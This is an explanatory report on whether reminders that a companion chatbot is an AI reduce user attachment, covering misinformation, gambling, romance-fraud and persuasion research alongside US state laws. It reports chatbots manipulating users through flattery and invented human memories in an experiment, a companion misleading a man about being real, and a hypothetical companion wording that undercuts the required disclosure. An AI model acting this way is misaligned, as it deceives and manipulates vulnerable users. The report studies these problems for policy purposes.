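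The two results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that behaviour matters twice as much as a label. The two teams asked different questions of different people, after 15 minutes in one case and up to four weeks in the other. One measure was a choice between pictures of two circles, and the other was a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A 5-point difference also means more on a question that people mostly answer alike. The gap between a warm and a cold model depends on how different the researchers made them. Their cold models deliberately avoided any relationship, and few companies would sell such a model as a companion.

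More importantly, the label lowered closeness compared with a false belief that the partner was human, whereas warmth increased attachment in people who already knew they were talking to an AI, as most companion users do. For these users, experimental evidence suggests that changing how the chatbot behaves would change attachment, but there is no comparable evidence for labelling it. This supports laws like New York's article 48, which restricts some of the behaviour that Kirk and colleagues classed as relationship-seeking, such as expressing emotions. But the evidence comes from adults, while article 48 protects only minors.

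A colder companion also has drawbacks. After saying goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8 percent of people felt worse about it, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent at the other settings. But people came to like the cold models more over the month, so a company that made its companion more reserved might lose fewer users than it expects.

### No trial of reminders on companion users

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned established users of companion chatbots to receive or not receive reminders that the chatbot is an AI. Campos-Castillo told Higley in February 2026 that there was "no clear evidence" that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Without a trial, nobody can show that reminders do harm either.

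Kirk and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to a labelling experiment. Every Friday their participants rated statements about "the AI", which reminded them about as plainly as article 47 requires. Participants' sadness at the end of the week still rose by about two points a week on average. This shows that attachment can grow despite regular reminders, but not whether it would have grown faster without them, because everyone answered the same questions.

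Trials that assign people to use a chatbot are also a poor way to find attached users. A month after the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, only six of the 65 Replika users who answered the follow-up survey were still using the app. To learn how a reminder affects an established relationship, researchers will need to recruit people who already have one.

Researchers could invite emotionally attached users to try a chatbot built for research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, found that participants' views of their own AI companion strongly predicted their views of "Study Bot", a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. A trial on a research chatbot could therefore capture some of what users feel about companions in general, but it couldn't show what happens when a reminder that the chatbot is an AI interrupts a conversation with the companion they have talked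 to every night for a year.

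## When the message comes: before, after or on a timer

No trial has tested reminders on attached users, so the nearest evidence about timing comes from research on false news, gambling and screen time. Some of these studies measured beliefs, and others measured feelings or behavior.

### The same tag before, during or after a headline

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, ran two experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 36 headlines from social media, half of them false, on a four-point scale. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag on a separate screen just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it right after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags, so the experiments measured lasting belief.

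| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

Brashier and colleagues think that people remember both a false claim and its correction, but that their memory of the correction fades. A "false" tag shown after someone has judged a headline works like the answer to a quiz question, which people remember better, especially if it surprises them. Someone who sees the tag first may not bother to take in the headline, and so has nothing to connect the tag with.

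The advantage of "after" over "during" came mostly from the true headlines. For false ones, tags shown after or during the headline lowered belief by similar amounts (0.12 and 0.08 points on the four-point scale), and tags shown before it had no detectable effect. These results matter more here because an AI disclosure is meant to correct a false belief. They suggest that a message beforehand isn't enough, but they don't clearly favour waiting until afterwards. The gains may also be short-lived. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which compared the same three timings, states in its full title that warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time".

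Brashier and colleagues found a benefit from tags that appeared seconds after people made a first guess about a headline and told them whether the guess was right. Any message to a person who has talked to a companion for months also comes after they have formed a view of it, but their situation may be different. Thongbue Wongbandue was in roughly the same position as the people in the experiments when he asked Billie whether she was real, since he had a tentative belief and wanted to check it. A user who has always known that their companion is software has no wrong guess to correct and won't be surprised by the message, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit.

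### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it. It usually draws on inoculation theory. People first hear that someone will try to manipulate them, then see a weak example with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique, such as using emotionally manipulative language or presenting two options as the only ones. The examples were harmless and funny, including a clip from *Family Guy*. In six experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched one of these videos were better at recognising the technique in invented social media posts than those who watched a video about freezer burn. The gains ranged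 from 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effect on which posts people said they would share was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.34, and this measured their intentions rather than what they actually shared.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked some viewers one question within a day, typically about 18 hours later. Viewers recognised the technique about 5 percent more often than a comparison group, slightly below the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would interest them. They couldn't find out how long the effect lasted, or whether viewers watched or shared anything different.

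Later results are mixed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that most studies ask people directly whether a post uses a manipulation technique, which tells them what to look for. They instead tested whether people notice manipulation on their own and stop engaging with it, and found a limited benefit. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

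An operator can't prebunk a bond that already exists, but it could still warn a user who has been attached for months about situations they haven't met yet. For example, the companion may plead with them to stay when they say goodnight, or an update may change its personality overnight, as happened to Replika's users. The warning about updates might well make the change less of a shock. The warning about pleading may fail because inoculation is supposed to protect people against persuasion they don't want, and someone who looks forward to hearing that the companion missed them may not want that protection.

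### A briefing or a bark

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared an advance briefing with warnings during a chatbot conversation. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate them at ten points, for example by flattering them or claiming to have human memories, such as the smell of bread. Some participants read a briefing on the chatbot's five tactics before they started. Others had an animated dog beside the chat that barked and showed a dismissible warning when a separate AI model detected a tactic.

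Participants without any help accepted 71.7 percent of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7 percent for those with the barking dog. The briefing made no significant difference, and neither did a stricter version of the dog that made people write a reply to each warning before continuing (63.0 percent).

The warnings changed behaviour, but after the tasks, participants who had seen them reported no more awareness of manipulation than the others. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent never did. Across all groups, people flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic (14 percent of the time), yet still accepted 73.3 percent of the suggestions that came with those claims.

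This favours a warning at the moment of manipulation over one beforehand, but each group had only about 30 people, and they were choosing hotels, not talking to someone they loved. The dog also told them something specific about the message they had just read. "This is an AI" would have been a much weaker warning because they already knew it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports another experiment that tested that statement directly. Before a conversation about a policy issue, about 500 people saw an AI label, about 500 saw a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and about 500 saw neither. Of those who saw the label, 97.8 percent remembered it. But 98 percent of the people who saw neither also knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 percent of them reported remembering a label that had never appeared. The notice about persuasion made the chatbot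 less persuasive, even though fewer people (79.1 percent) remembered it. So a message beforehand can affect people's opinions if it gives them new information. For someone who has used a companion chatbot for months, the equivalent might be a statement of what the company gains when the user stays longer.

### A pop-up after 1,000 games

Online gambling provides the closest field evidence on interrupting people absorbed in a screen. Many gambling sites show players pop-up messages during long sessions, and New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt play at irregular intervals of no more than 30 minutes. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021) pooled 18 studies in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*. On average, pop-ups improved behaviour, such as how much people bet or whether they kept to a limit, by about half a standard deviation.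 They improved various mental measures, from remembering the message to beliefs about luck, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

These averages are larger than the label effects in the experiments on AI partners, but 14 of the 18 studies took place entirely in laboratories, and only two followed people up afterwards, for one week and two weeks. The results also varied widely. The studies with the largest effects used messages about the player's own gambling, such as a notice that they had reached a limit they had set. Those with no effect used generic statements, such as that the player couldn't influence the outcome, and an AI disclosure is also a generic statement.

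One online casino showed a pop-up to anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. The plain version stated the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue. In September 2013 the casino replaced it with a longer message, which added that few people play that long, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that taking a break often helps. Auer and Griffiths (2015) compared the three months before and after the change in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*. The table also includes an earlier study of the plain message, which Bjørseth and colleagues describe.

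| What players saw after 1,000 games | Sessions that got that far | Sessions that ended there |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (earlier study) | 4,220 | 5 (0.1%) |
| Plain message (earlier study) | 4,205 | 45 (1.1%) |
| Plain message, before September 2013 | 11,232 | 75 (0.7%) |
| Longer message, from September 2013 | 11,878 | 169 (1.4%) |

The pop-ups changed behaviour, and the longer text worked better, but more than 98 percent of sessions continued even after the longer message. Of the 139 players who stopped at that message, 98 ignored it in at least one other session. Only about 1.5 percent of all sessions reached 1,000 games in the first place, just as few conversations with a companion will reach three hours.

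Auer and Griffiths attribute the doubling entirely to the new text. However, they compared two periods and didn't assign players at random, and the new message may have stood out partly because it was new. The plain message had worked better in the earlier study (1.1 percent) than in 2013 (0.7 percent), perhaps because players had got used to it, although the players may also have changed. Griffiths has consulted for gambling companies, which have an interest in showing that mild measures work.

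If the three-hour reminder worked as well as the longer gambling message, about 14 of every 1,000 users who saw it would log off. That may be a good result for one sentence if the aim is to interrupt use, but we still wouldn't know whether those 14 users were less attached the next day.

### Asking people about their own use

Researchers have also compared plain information with questions that prompt people to assess their own play. Several earlier studies had favoured the questions. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021) tested both in a randomised trial, reported in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*. Participants gambled with their own money on their favourite website at a hospital laboratory in Nantes, and each saw four pop-ups during the session. One group saw information, such as "All gambling games are part chance", another saw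 questions, such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?", and a third saw blank pop-ups. The analysis included 58 people.

During the session, neither the questions nor the information clearly changed how much people bet or how long they played. Of the people shown questions, 77 percent could recall one, compared with 35 percent of those shown information. Two weeks later, people who bet on sports or horses had spent less time gambling if they had seen the questions instead of blank pop-ups. That result may be due to chance, because it comes from one subgroup of a small trial that tested many outcomes.

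More than half of the participants also found the pop-ups disturbing. The figure was 68.7 percent among gamblers already showing some signs of a problem, who most needed the messages. Caillon and colleagues suggest that many players ignored the content because they believed they already knew it. Most attached users likewise believe they already know what an AI disclosure tells them.

A companion chatbot could ask its user, "Have you talked to anyone else today?" The question is about reliance, which a "not a human" reminder doesn't address, and the user can't dismiss it as something they already know. New York's law doesn't stop an operator from adding such a question to the required statement. But a lonely person whose answer is "no" might feel criticized, so the question carries some of the risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo see in reminders.

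Such a message could also arrive outside the conversation. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes two studies in which university students reported gambling less after receiving a single comparison of their gambling with that of other students. Between conversations, a companion app could send users a weekly summary of the hours they spend on it. However, the students may have underreported their gambling, and they weren't emotionally attached to what they gambled on, as some users are to a chatbot.

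### When the interruption is compulsory

Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, makes players stop for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the operator randomly assigned 23,234 players to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes for about a month. The researchers measured how long players stayed away after a break ended.

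Players stayed away longer after longer breaks. Those who usually came back fastest had typically returned about ten seconds after a break ended. After a 15-minute break, they stayed away almost twenty times as long, which was still only around three minutes. More patient players' time away rose from about a minute and a half to roughly a quarter of an hour. Once people started again, they bet as much as players who had had a shorter break.

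When the experiment ended and everyone went back to 90-second breaks, most of the effect disappeared. Only players who had sat through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still stayed away about 60 percent longer than before. About 97 percent of players in every group were still customers.

Compulsory breaks therefore change behaviour more than messages do, but mainly while they are in force. A companion service could copy them, and the Norwegian results suggest that it wouldn't lose many customers. The danger is that a break could shut out someone who is describing suicidal thoughts. Slot machines don't need an exception for this, but a companion app would have to recognise such conversations reliably before it locked anyone out.

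### A minute and a half on TikTok

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a prompt that appears when users under 18 reach 60 minutes in a day. They can bypass it or turn it off. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024, and parts of the complaint that should have been redacted became public by mistake. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the complaint describes an experiment in which the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, about 1.4 percent.

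The measured change in behaviour is tiny, but an average can hide larger effects on a few people. If one teenager in 30 had stopped 45 minutes earlier and the rest had ignored the prompt, the average would also have fallen by a minute and a half.

TikTok may not have wanted a bigger effect. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if teenagers cut their use by more than 10 percent. TikTok replied that the complaint takes misleading quotes and outdated documents out of context. If the allegations are right, the experiment tested a prompt whose designer didn't want it to work, and a better one might do more. Companion operators have the same incentive, and New York's law lets them design their own reminders.

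### Getting used to a warning

Habituation can begin within a single session. Caillon and colleagues recorded how long each pop-up stayed on the screen before the gambler closed it:

| Pop-up | First showing | Fourth showing |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 6.5 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Information, different each time | 8.7 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Question, different each time | 8.6 seconds | 7.8 seconds |

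People soon learned that the blank pop-ups contained nothing and closed them faster. They kept the ones with new text each time open for about as long as before. These times are a rough guide to attention, because only 23 people saw the blank version and a pop-up can stay open while somebody looks away. But research on computer security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, also found that repeated warnings lose their effect and that changing their appearance slows the decline.

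In one brain-imaging study, warnings that interrupted people in the middle of a task competed with it for attention, and people tended to disregard them. People disregarded the same warnings much less often at quieter moments.

A companion user who sees New York's opening notice every day reads the same sentence 365 times a year. An operator could vary the wording and time the reminders better. The law requires a reminder at least every three hours, so an operator could send one after two and a half, when the user comes back from making dinner, instead of in the middle of a confession. Both changes would be easy, but they would only help users notice the message.

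### A clock or a trigger

With a timer, the operator doesn't have to analyse what the user writes, and a regulator can check the logs. But the message arrives at an arbitrary moment, when the user may be joking about a film or in severe distress. The operator can instead send the message in response to what the user or the chatbot has just written, but its value then depends a great deal on what triggers it.

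Triggering a disclosure makes the most sense when a user sincerely asks whether the companion is real. The user wants a doubt settled, so the answer works as feedback, as it did for Brashier and colleagues' participants. Operators will sometimes misjudge the question, because people also ask it as a line in a story they are writing with the chatbot. When unsure, operators should answer truthfully, because spoiling a scene does less harm than leaving a confused man to believe that a woman is waiting for him in New York. Even if operators always judged the question correctly, this trigger would miss most attached users, who know the answer and have no reason to ask.

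A warning could also appear when the companion claims to be human or to have feelings, much as the dog barked at the chatbot's invented memories. False alarms would add up. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues had two people check the messages in their experiment, each saw manipulation in 2 of the 99 that were meant to be neutral. At that rate, a user who received 200 harmless messages in an evening would get about four mistaken warnings. Correct warnings would be a bigger nuisance, because a romantic companion expresses feelings in nearly every message. The user would see the warning constantly and soon stop reading it. Stopping the companion from making these claims, as New York will require for minors from January, would be simpler.

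If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that reminders do more harm in emotional conversations, distress is the most dangerous trigger for a reminder. When a user shows signs of distress, the operator should hold the reminder back and offer help from a person. None of the experiments on timing tested this.

Pausing reminders during emotional conversations has its own risks. Many people use companions mainly to talk about their feelings, so an operator that was free to do this could end up withholding reminders from the very users legislators had in mind. Pausing could also seriously harm a distressed user who believes the companion is human and may urgently need to be told the truth. Another user who writes the same words may have known for years that it is an AI and be hurt by hearing it again, and the operator can't tell the two apart from their distress alone.

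## Who delivers the message

New York's article 47 allows the notice to be spoken or written, so an operator could show it as a banner or perhaps have the companion deliver it during the conversation. The message could also come from an outside authority, such as a regulator or the police, or from a friend, relative or therapist.

| Messenger | Who controls the words | Can answer the user's questions | Why an attached user might ignore it |
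|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | Operator | No | It looks like legal text |
| Companion | Operator, through training and instructions | Yes | The user may think the company forced the companion to write it |
| Outside authority | The authority | Sometimes | It comes from a stranger who seems to oppose the relationship |
| Friend, relative or therapist | That person | Yes | The user may expect to be judged, or may never have mentioned the companion |

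A user may feel that the disclosure banner comes from the operator and the chat messages come from the companion, but the operator is responsible for both.

### Told that the person they love does not exist

Victims of romance fraud often hear from a bank, the police or their family that the person they love isn't real. The fraudster builds an online relationship under an invented identity, sometimes over months, and then asks for money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, with losses ranging from £100 to £428,249.

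According to the FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025), victims gave their bank misleading explanations in 42 percent of the cases, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the fraudster in person, and one produced fabricated documents to justify a payment. Elisabeth Carter, who studies the language of fraud, told Mastercard that fraudsters often groom victims to lie to their banks and to see the banks as interfering.

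One firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts, and nearly all of its cases in the review turned out badly. Staff at other firms did better when they discussed the customer's own story. One employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams and encouraged them to look for similarities with their own experience. When the employee called back, the customer confirmed their suspicions, and the firm prevented further losses. Other staff suggested a reverse image search, which shows where else a photograph appears online, or helped victims check the fraudster's claims. One firm called a victim 11 times in six weeks.

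Under a national scheme, British banks can alert the police to a suspected fraud, but firms told the FCA that customers sometimes remain under the fraudster's influence even after the police intervene. One firm closed a customer's account after several attempts to persuade them had failed.

The FCA's review covered only customers who had lost money, so it left out those who believed the first warning and can't show how often any of these approaches works. Some of the failures had nothing to do with stubborn victims. One customer told staff about a plan to send cryptocurrency to Iraq for a "partner" in the military, and staff approved the payment even after seeing screenshots of the conversations.

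In Project Sunbird, the police and the consumer protection agency in Western Australia used financial data to find people who seemed to be sending money to fraudsters in West Africa, and sent them a joint letter. The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* reports that 66 percent stopped sending money and another 14 percent sent less. People who kept sending money got a second letter, which was more detailed according to WA ScamNet, the state's scam information service. Of those people, 44 percent stopped. If everyone who kept sending money received the second letter, about 81 percent of the original group had stopped after both.

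These numbers are far higher than anything the gambling pop-ups achieved. But they come from comparing the same people's transfers before and after the letter, so they include anyone who would have stopped anyway, perhaps because they had run out of money. If half of the recipients would have stopped without a letter, the first letter stopped 16 people in every 100, not 66. Some recipients may also have started sending money to countries that the project didn't monitor.

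### Where the comparison fails

Victims of romance fraud are wrong about who they are talking to. A bank employee can disprove the fraudster's story with a photograph, and a victim who accepts the evidence learns that a thief has been taking their money. Most companion users already knew they would be talking to an AI when they downloaded the app, so a disclosure tells them nothing new. The Australian letter also concerned one specific action, sending money abroad, while a notice that the companion isn't human doesn't call for any action.

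The comparison fits much better for someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was on his way to meet a woman who didn't exist. A phone call from a person who knew about Billie and could explain that she was a chatbot might have convinced him when a label didn't. The comparison partly fits users who think their companion loves them, since they may also be mistaken, but nobody can check that claim online.

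How victims feel after they accept the truth may be more relevant to attached users. *Romance Scams*, a paper on a possible treatment, cites interviews in which most victims found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Most also found it hard to separate the criminal from the invented partner, even after learning who the criminal was. So people can accept that a partner never existed and still miss them. Fraud victims no longer hear from the partner, but a companion chatbot is still there after the disclosure, with the same name and memories.

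### Friends and relatives

A trusted person knows the user, has nothing to sell, and can offer company as well as information. In the trial with first-semester students, only those who texted another person became less lonely. A friend's dinner invitation addresses the user's reliance on the companion, which a banner can't do.

But friends and relatives can help only if they know what is going on. Wongbandue's family had never heard of Billie, and Sewell Setzer's therapist never learned about the app. Companion users may keep the relationship secret out of shame, which also keeps many fraud victims from reporting the crime. People also confide in chatbots partly to avoid being judged, so a worried relative who ridicules them may confirm that the chatbot is the better listener. Carter recommends explaining in non-judgmental language to raise doubts, and her advice seems just as sensible here.

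Relatives who do know may find that the company won't listen to them. In one of the FCA's cases, a father told his child's bank about both the fraud and the underlying vulnerabilities. The bank did nothing, the fraud went on for nearly 18 months, and the victim lost £121,000. Other firms were reluctant to act on such reports because the relatives weren't authorised to discuss the account. The FCA now suggests that firms that suspect fraud or coercion consider engaging even with relatives who lack formal authority.

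An operator could also accept reports from relatives, for example that a user has dementia and thinks the character is a real woman. It would have to guard against reports from relatives who only disapprove of the relationship, because an adult who knows the companion is an AI and enjoys it has a right to be left alone.

Another problem with relying on an outside authority is that few people ask one for help in time. *In their own words*, a Dutch study of fraud victims and people who narrowly avoided becoming victims, found that only 2.2 percent of respondents had avoided a fraud by contacting their bank. In Project Sunbird, the authorities didn't wait for people to ask, because they could see the money moving. To find attached companion users in the same way, a regulator would need records of intimate conversations, or at least of how long people spend in them. Few users would accept that,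 and a letter based on such records might well frighten them more than it helped.

### An argument instead of an announcement

The bank employees who succeeded gave customers reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether an AI could persuade people who believed in conspiracy theories the same way. The 2,190 participants each described a theory they believed, explained what had convinced them, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute their reasons in three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A comparison group instead talked to the model about something unrelated. The researchers told all participants that the conversation was with an AI.

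Arguing with the AI lowered confidence by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another, a fall of about 20 percent. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of the people who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the others. Confidence had not risen again when the researchers contacted these participants ten days and two months later.

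*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this worked by removing parts of the conversation one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people.

| What the AI did | Fall in belief (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Argued with evidence | 10.9 |
| Argued with evidence, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Gave the facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
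| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Argued with evidence | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Talked about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The researchers could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points in the first experiment, so being open about the AI's aim may have made it slightly less persuasive. In the version without evidence, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to empathy. An AI disclosure resembles this version because it makes a claim without giving reasons.

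The single message kept about 79 percent of the conversation's effect, which is encouraging for regulators. An operator could therefore write one good message, but it would have to address each user's own reasons for believing that the companion cares, which no fixed banner can do.

There are three reasons to expect less from such a message. First, the researchers kept only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more, so everyone had a belief to lower. A user who already accepts that the companion is software has no such belief. Second, if a user does have a doubtful belief, such as that the companion loves them, the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against a claim like a stolen election. Third, in the 2024 experiments, people who rated their theory as most important to their view of the world lowered their belief by only 5.8 points, though Costello and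 colleagues found no clear difference of this kind in 2026.

The effect may also fade faster than it does for conspiracy theories, because a companion keeps messaging the user. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations in which an AI corrects false beliefs build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. If the same holds for companion users, someone who gives up one belief after such a conversation may still accept the companion's next claim.

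### Whether the arguing AI should look human

If people listened to the AI in these experiments because they thought a machine was impartial, a human messenger might do worse. Two studies tested this by labeling the AI as human, and their results conflict.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". The label made no detectable difference, but it was rather weak. At the end of the study, only 45 percent of the "expert" group wrote about their partner in a way that clearly implied a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

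*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) used a stronger deception, telling some participants that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and adding delays and spelling mistakes. All 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person. People also saw the partner as less neutral when it was labelled an AI. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left more trusting participants in the group told they were talking to a person.

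Ballot and colleagues suggest that the topic explains the disagreement, since health matters more to people personally, or that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative. The AI label reduced the persuasive effect by between zero and almost half, but arguments from an openly labelled AI still worked. If the larger estimate is right, a trained human counsellor with the same facts might persuade users better than a chatbot, though few counsellors could answer every user at midnight.

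Suspicion of the messenger's motives can matter too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive, by up to 0.31 standard deviations, when researchers presented it as politically biased. An operator isn't neutral about its own companion chatbot either, and users know that it earns money from them.

### Hearing it from the companion

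An attached user may trust the companion more than the company, so the companion might seem the ideal messenger. The best available evidence on how people react when a chatbot says it is an AI comes from *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most, the chatbot showed one of 15 behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, calling the user "my darling", or mentioning that it was an AI. In the rest, it had no special instructions.

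Two groups then rated the chatbots, one of 628 people in the United States and one of 3,646 people across the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. In the American group, chatbots that mentioned being an AI scored lower on likability and on cognitive trust, which is willingness to rely on the chatbot for information (coefficients of −0.11 for both). The cognitive trust result is borderline after the researchers correct for the number of tests they ran. In the four-country group, these chatbots scored lower on likability (−0.08), on how human they seemed (−0.15) and on affective trust, which is willingness to be emotionally open with the chatbot (−0.06). The paper lists no effect on cognitive trust in that group.

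Supporters of disclosure want users to find companions a bit less human and to confide in them less, so they could read this as a success. But the effects are small, and the raters were very different from attached users. They read transcripts of conversations they hadn't taken part in, didn't know that a model had written both sides, and had no companion to lose. Of the American raters, 43.5 percent never used AI.

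In the American group, a chatbot that claimed a romantic relationship with the user lost three times as much likability (−0.34) as one that mentioned being an AI. People who pay for a companion with the status of partner or spouse presumably like such claims, so their tastes differ greatly from the raters'. The analysis also left out conversations in which users asked the chatbot about itself, so it doesn't measure how people react to a truthful answer to "are you real?"

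The companion's main advantage as a messenger is credibility. Wongbandue asked Billie, not Meta, and a plain answer would have come from the source he had chosen to believe. Users who think the company is lying about its product might also take the companion's word more seriously. But this advantage may disappear for the users who most firmly believe their companion is conscious. They can decide the company made it deny this, much as people discount a statement a hostage reads to a camera. The denial could then make them feel sorry for the companion and more protective of it.

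The disadvantage of having the companion deliver the message is that it may distress the user. A banner that reads "not a human" is impersonal, but the same words from a companion may feel like rejection by a partner. It would be worse if the companion added that it doesn't love the user, or if its tone suddenly changed. Replika's users mourned when an update made their companions seem like different people, and a companion that drops its character every three hours to recite a legal notice might cause a milder form of the same experience. No experiment has measured this. Some users would probably just be annoyed, but the risk seems real for an isolated person in the middle of a painful conversation.

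A disclosure from the companion itself is most likely to do more good than harm when a user sincerely asks whether the companion is real, which is also the best time for a disclosure. A user who already knows and hasn't asked would be distressed without learning anything. For routine reminders, a banner is therefore safer, though less persuasive, provided the companion doesn't contradict it.

Operators also have a reason to soften a companion's disclosures. If admitting to being an AI makes a chatbot less likable, every clear admission hurts the company, which largely controls the companion's wording. Suppose a companion writes, "I'm supposed to remind you that I'm not human, but you and I know that what we have is real." This includes the statement that New York requires, but it also invites the user to side with the companion against the reminder. It may even deepen the attachment, because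 the companion is sharing a secret with the user.

New York's new rules would probably forbid such a line to a minor, since they bar outputs implying a personal relationship. For adults, article 47 prescribes the content of the notice but not what the companion may add. A legislator who wanted the companion to deliver the message would also have to regulate what it says next, which is much harder to write into a statute than the notice.

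## How a regulator could test a disclosure

Legislators set the wording and timing of these messages and let operators choose the messenger, without a trial of any option. Some states will soon require annual reports from operators, but these won't show whether a reminder changes anything.

### What operators will report

From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and to describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but they cannot include the results because the report may contain "only" the referral counts and protocols.

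Suppose an operator reports 40,000 referrals for one year and 60,000 for the next. Perhaps more of its users were suicidal, but the service may also have grown, got better at detecting distress, or changed what it counts as a referral. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators to standardise their definitions of "referral", which would make each company's figures more consistent but not comparable with another company's. Referral counts are also a poor measure of whether reminders work, because SB 243 requires reminders only for known minors. If the reminder halved the time those minors spent with companions, the number of referrals across all users might barely change.

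The California Legislature analysed an earlier draft of the bill that would have required operators to report how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts and how many times the chatbot had brought them up. Comparing the first figure with the number of referrals would at least have shown roughly how often a detected case led to help.

Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives its attorney general more discretion. He can demand any metrics needed to judge "the efficacy and reliability of implemented safeguards" (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The draft rules of August 2026 call for the total number of conversations alongside the referrals, and for the share of referrals that went to people who were actually at risk (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational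 Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026).

The draft also comes close to requiring a check on whether disclosures work. When deciding whether a service encourages emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the operator tests its "not a human" reminders. For voice products without a screen, it would consider whether the operator has tested minors' understanding that they are talking to an AI, and whether the disclosure "supports safer decision-making". But the draft sets no standard for disclosures to meet, and none of the metrics it lists for the annual report cover reminders. The first report would also be due on 1 July 2027 but cover all of 2027, which is presumably a mistake.

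The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to publish a quantitative analysis of compliance costs. That is a fair request, but the benefits would be much harder to analyze because nobody has measured them.

California has since added to its rules with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, operators must also document risk assessments for companion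 chatbots available to children. An operator could probably complete a risk assessment without measuring how reminders that a chatbot is an AI affect users.

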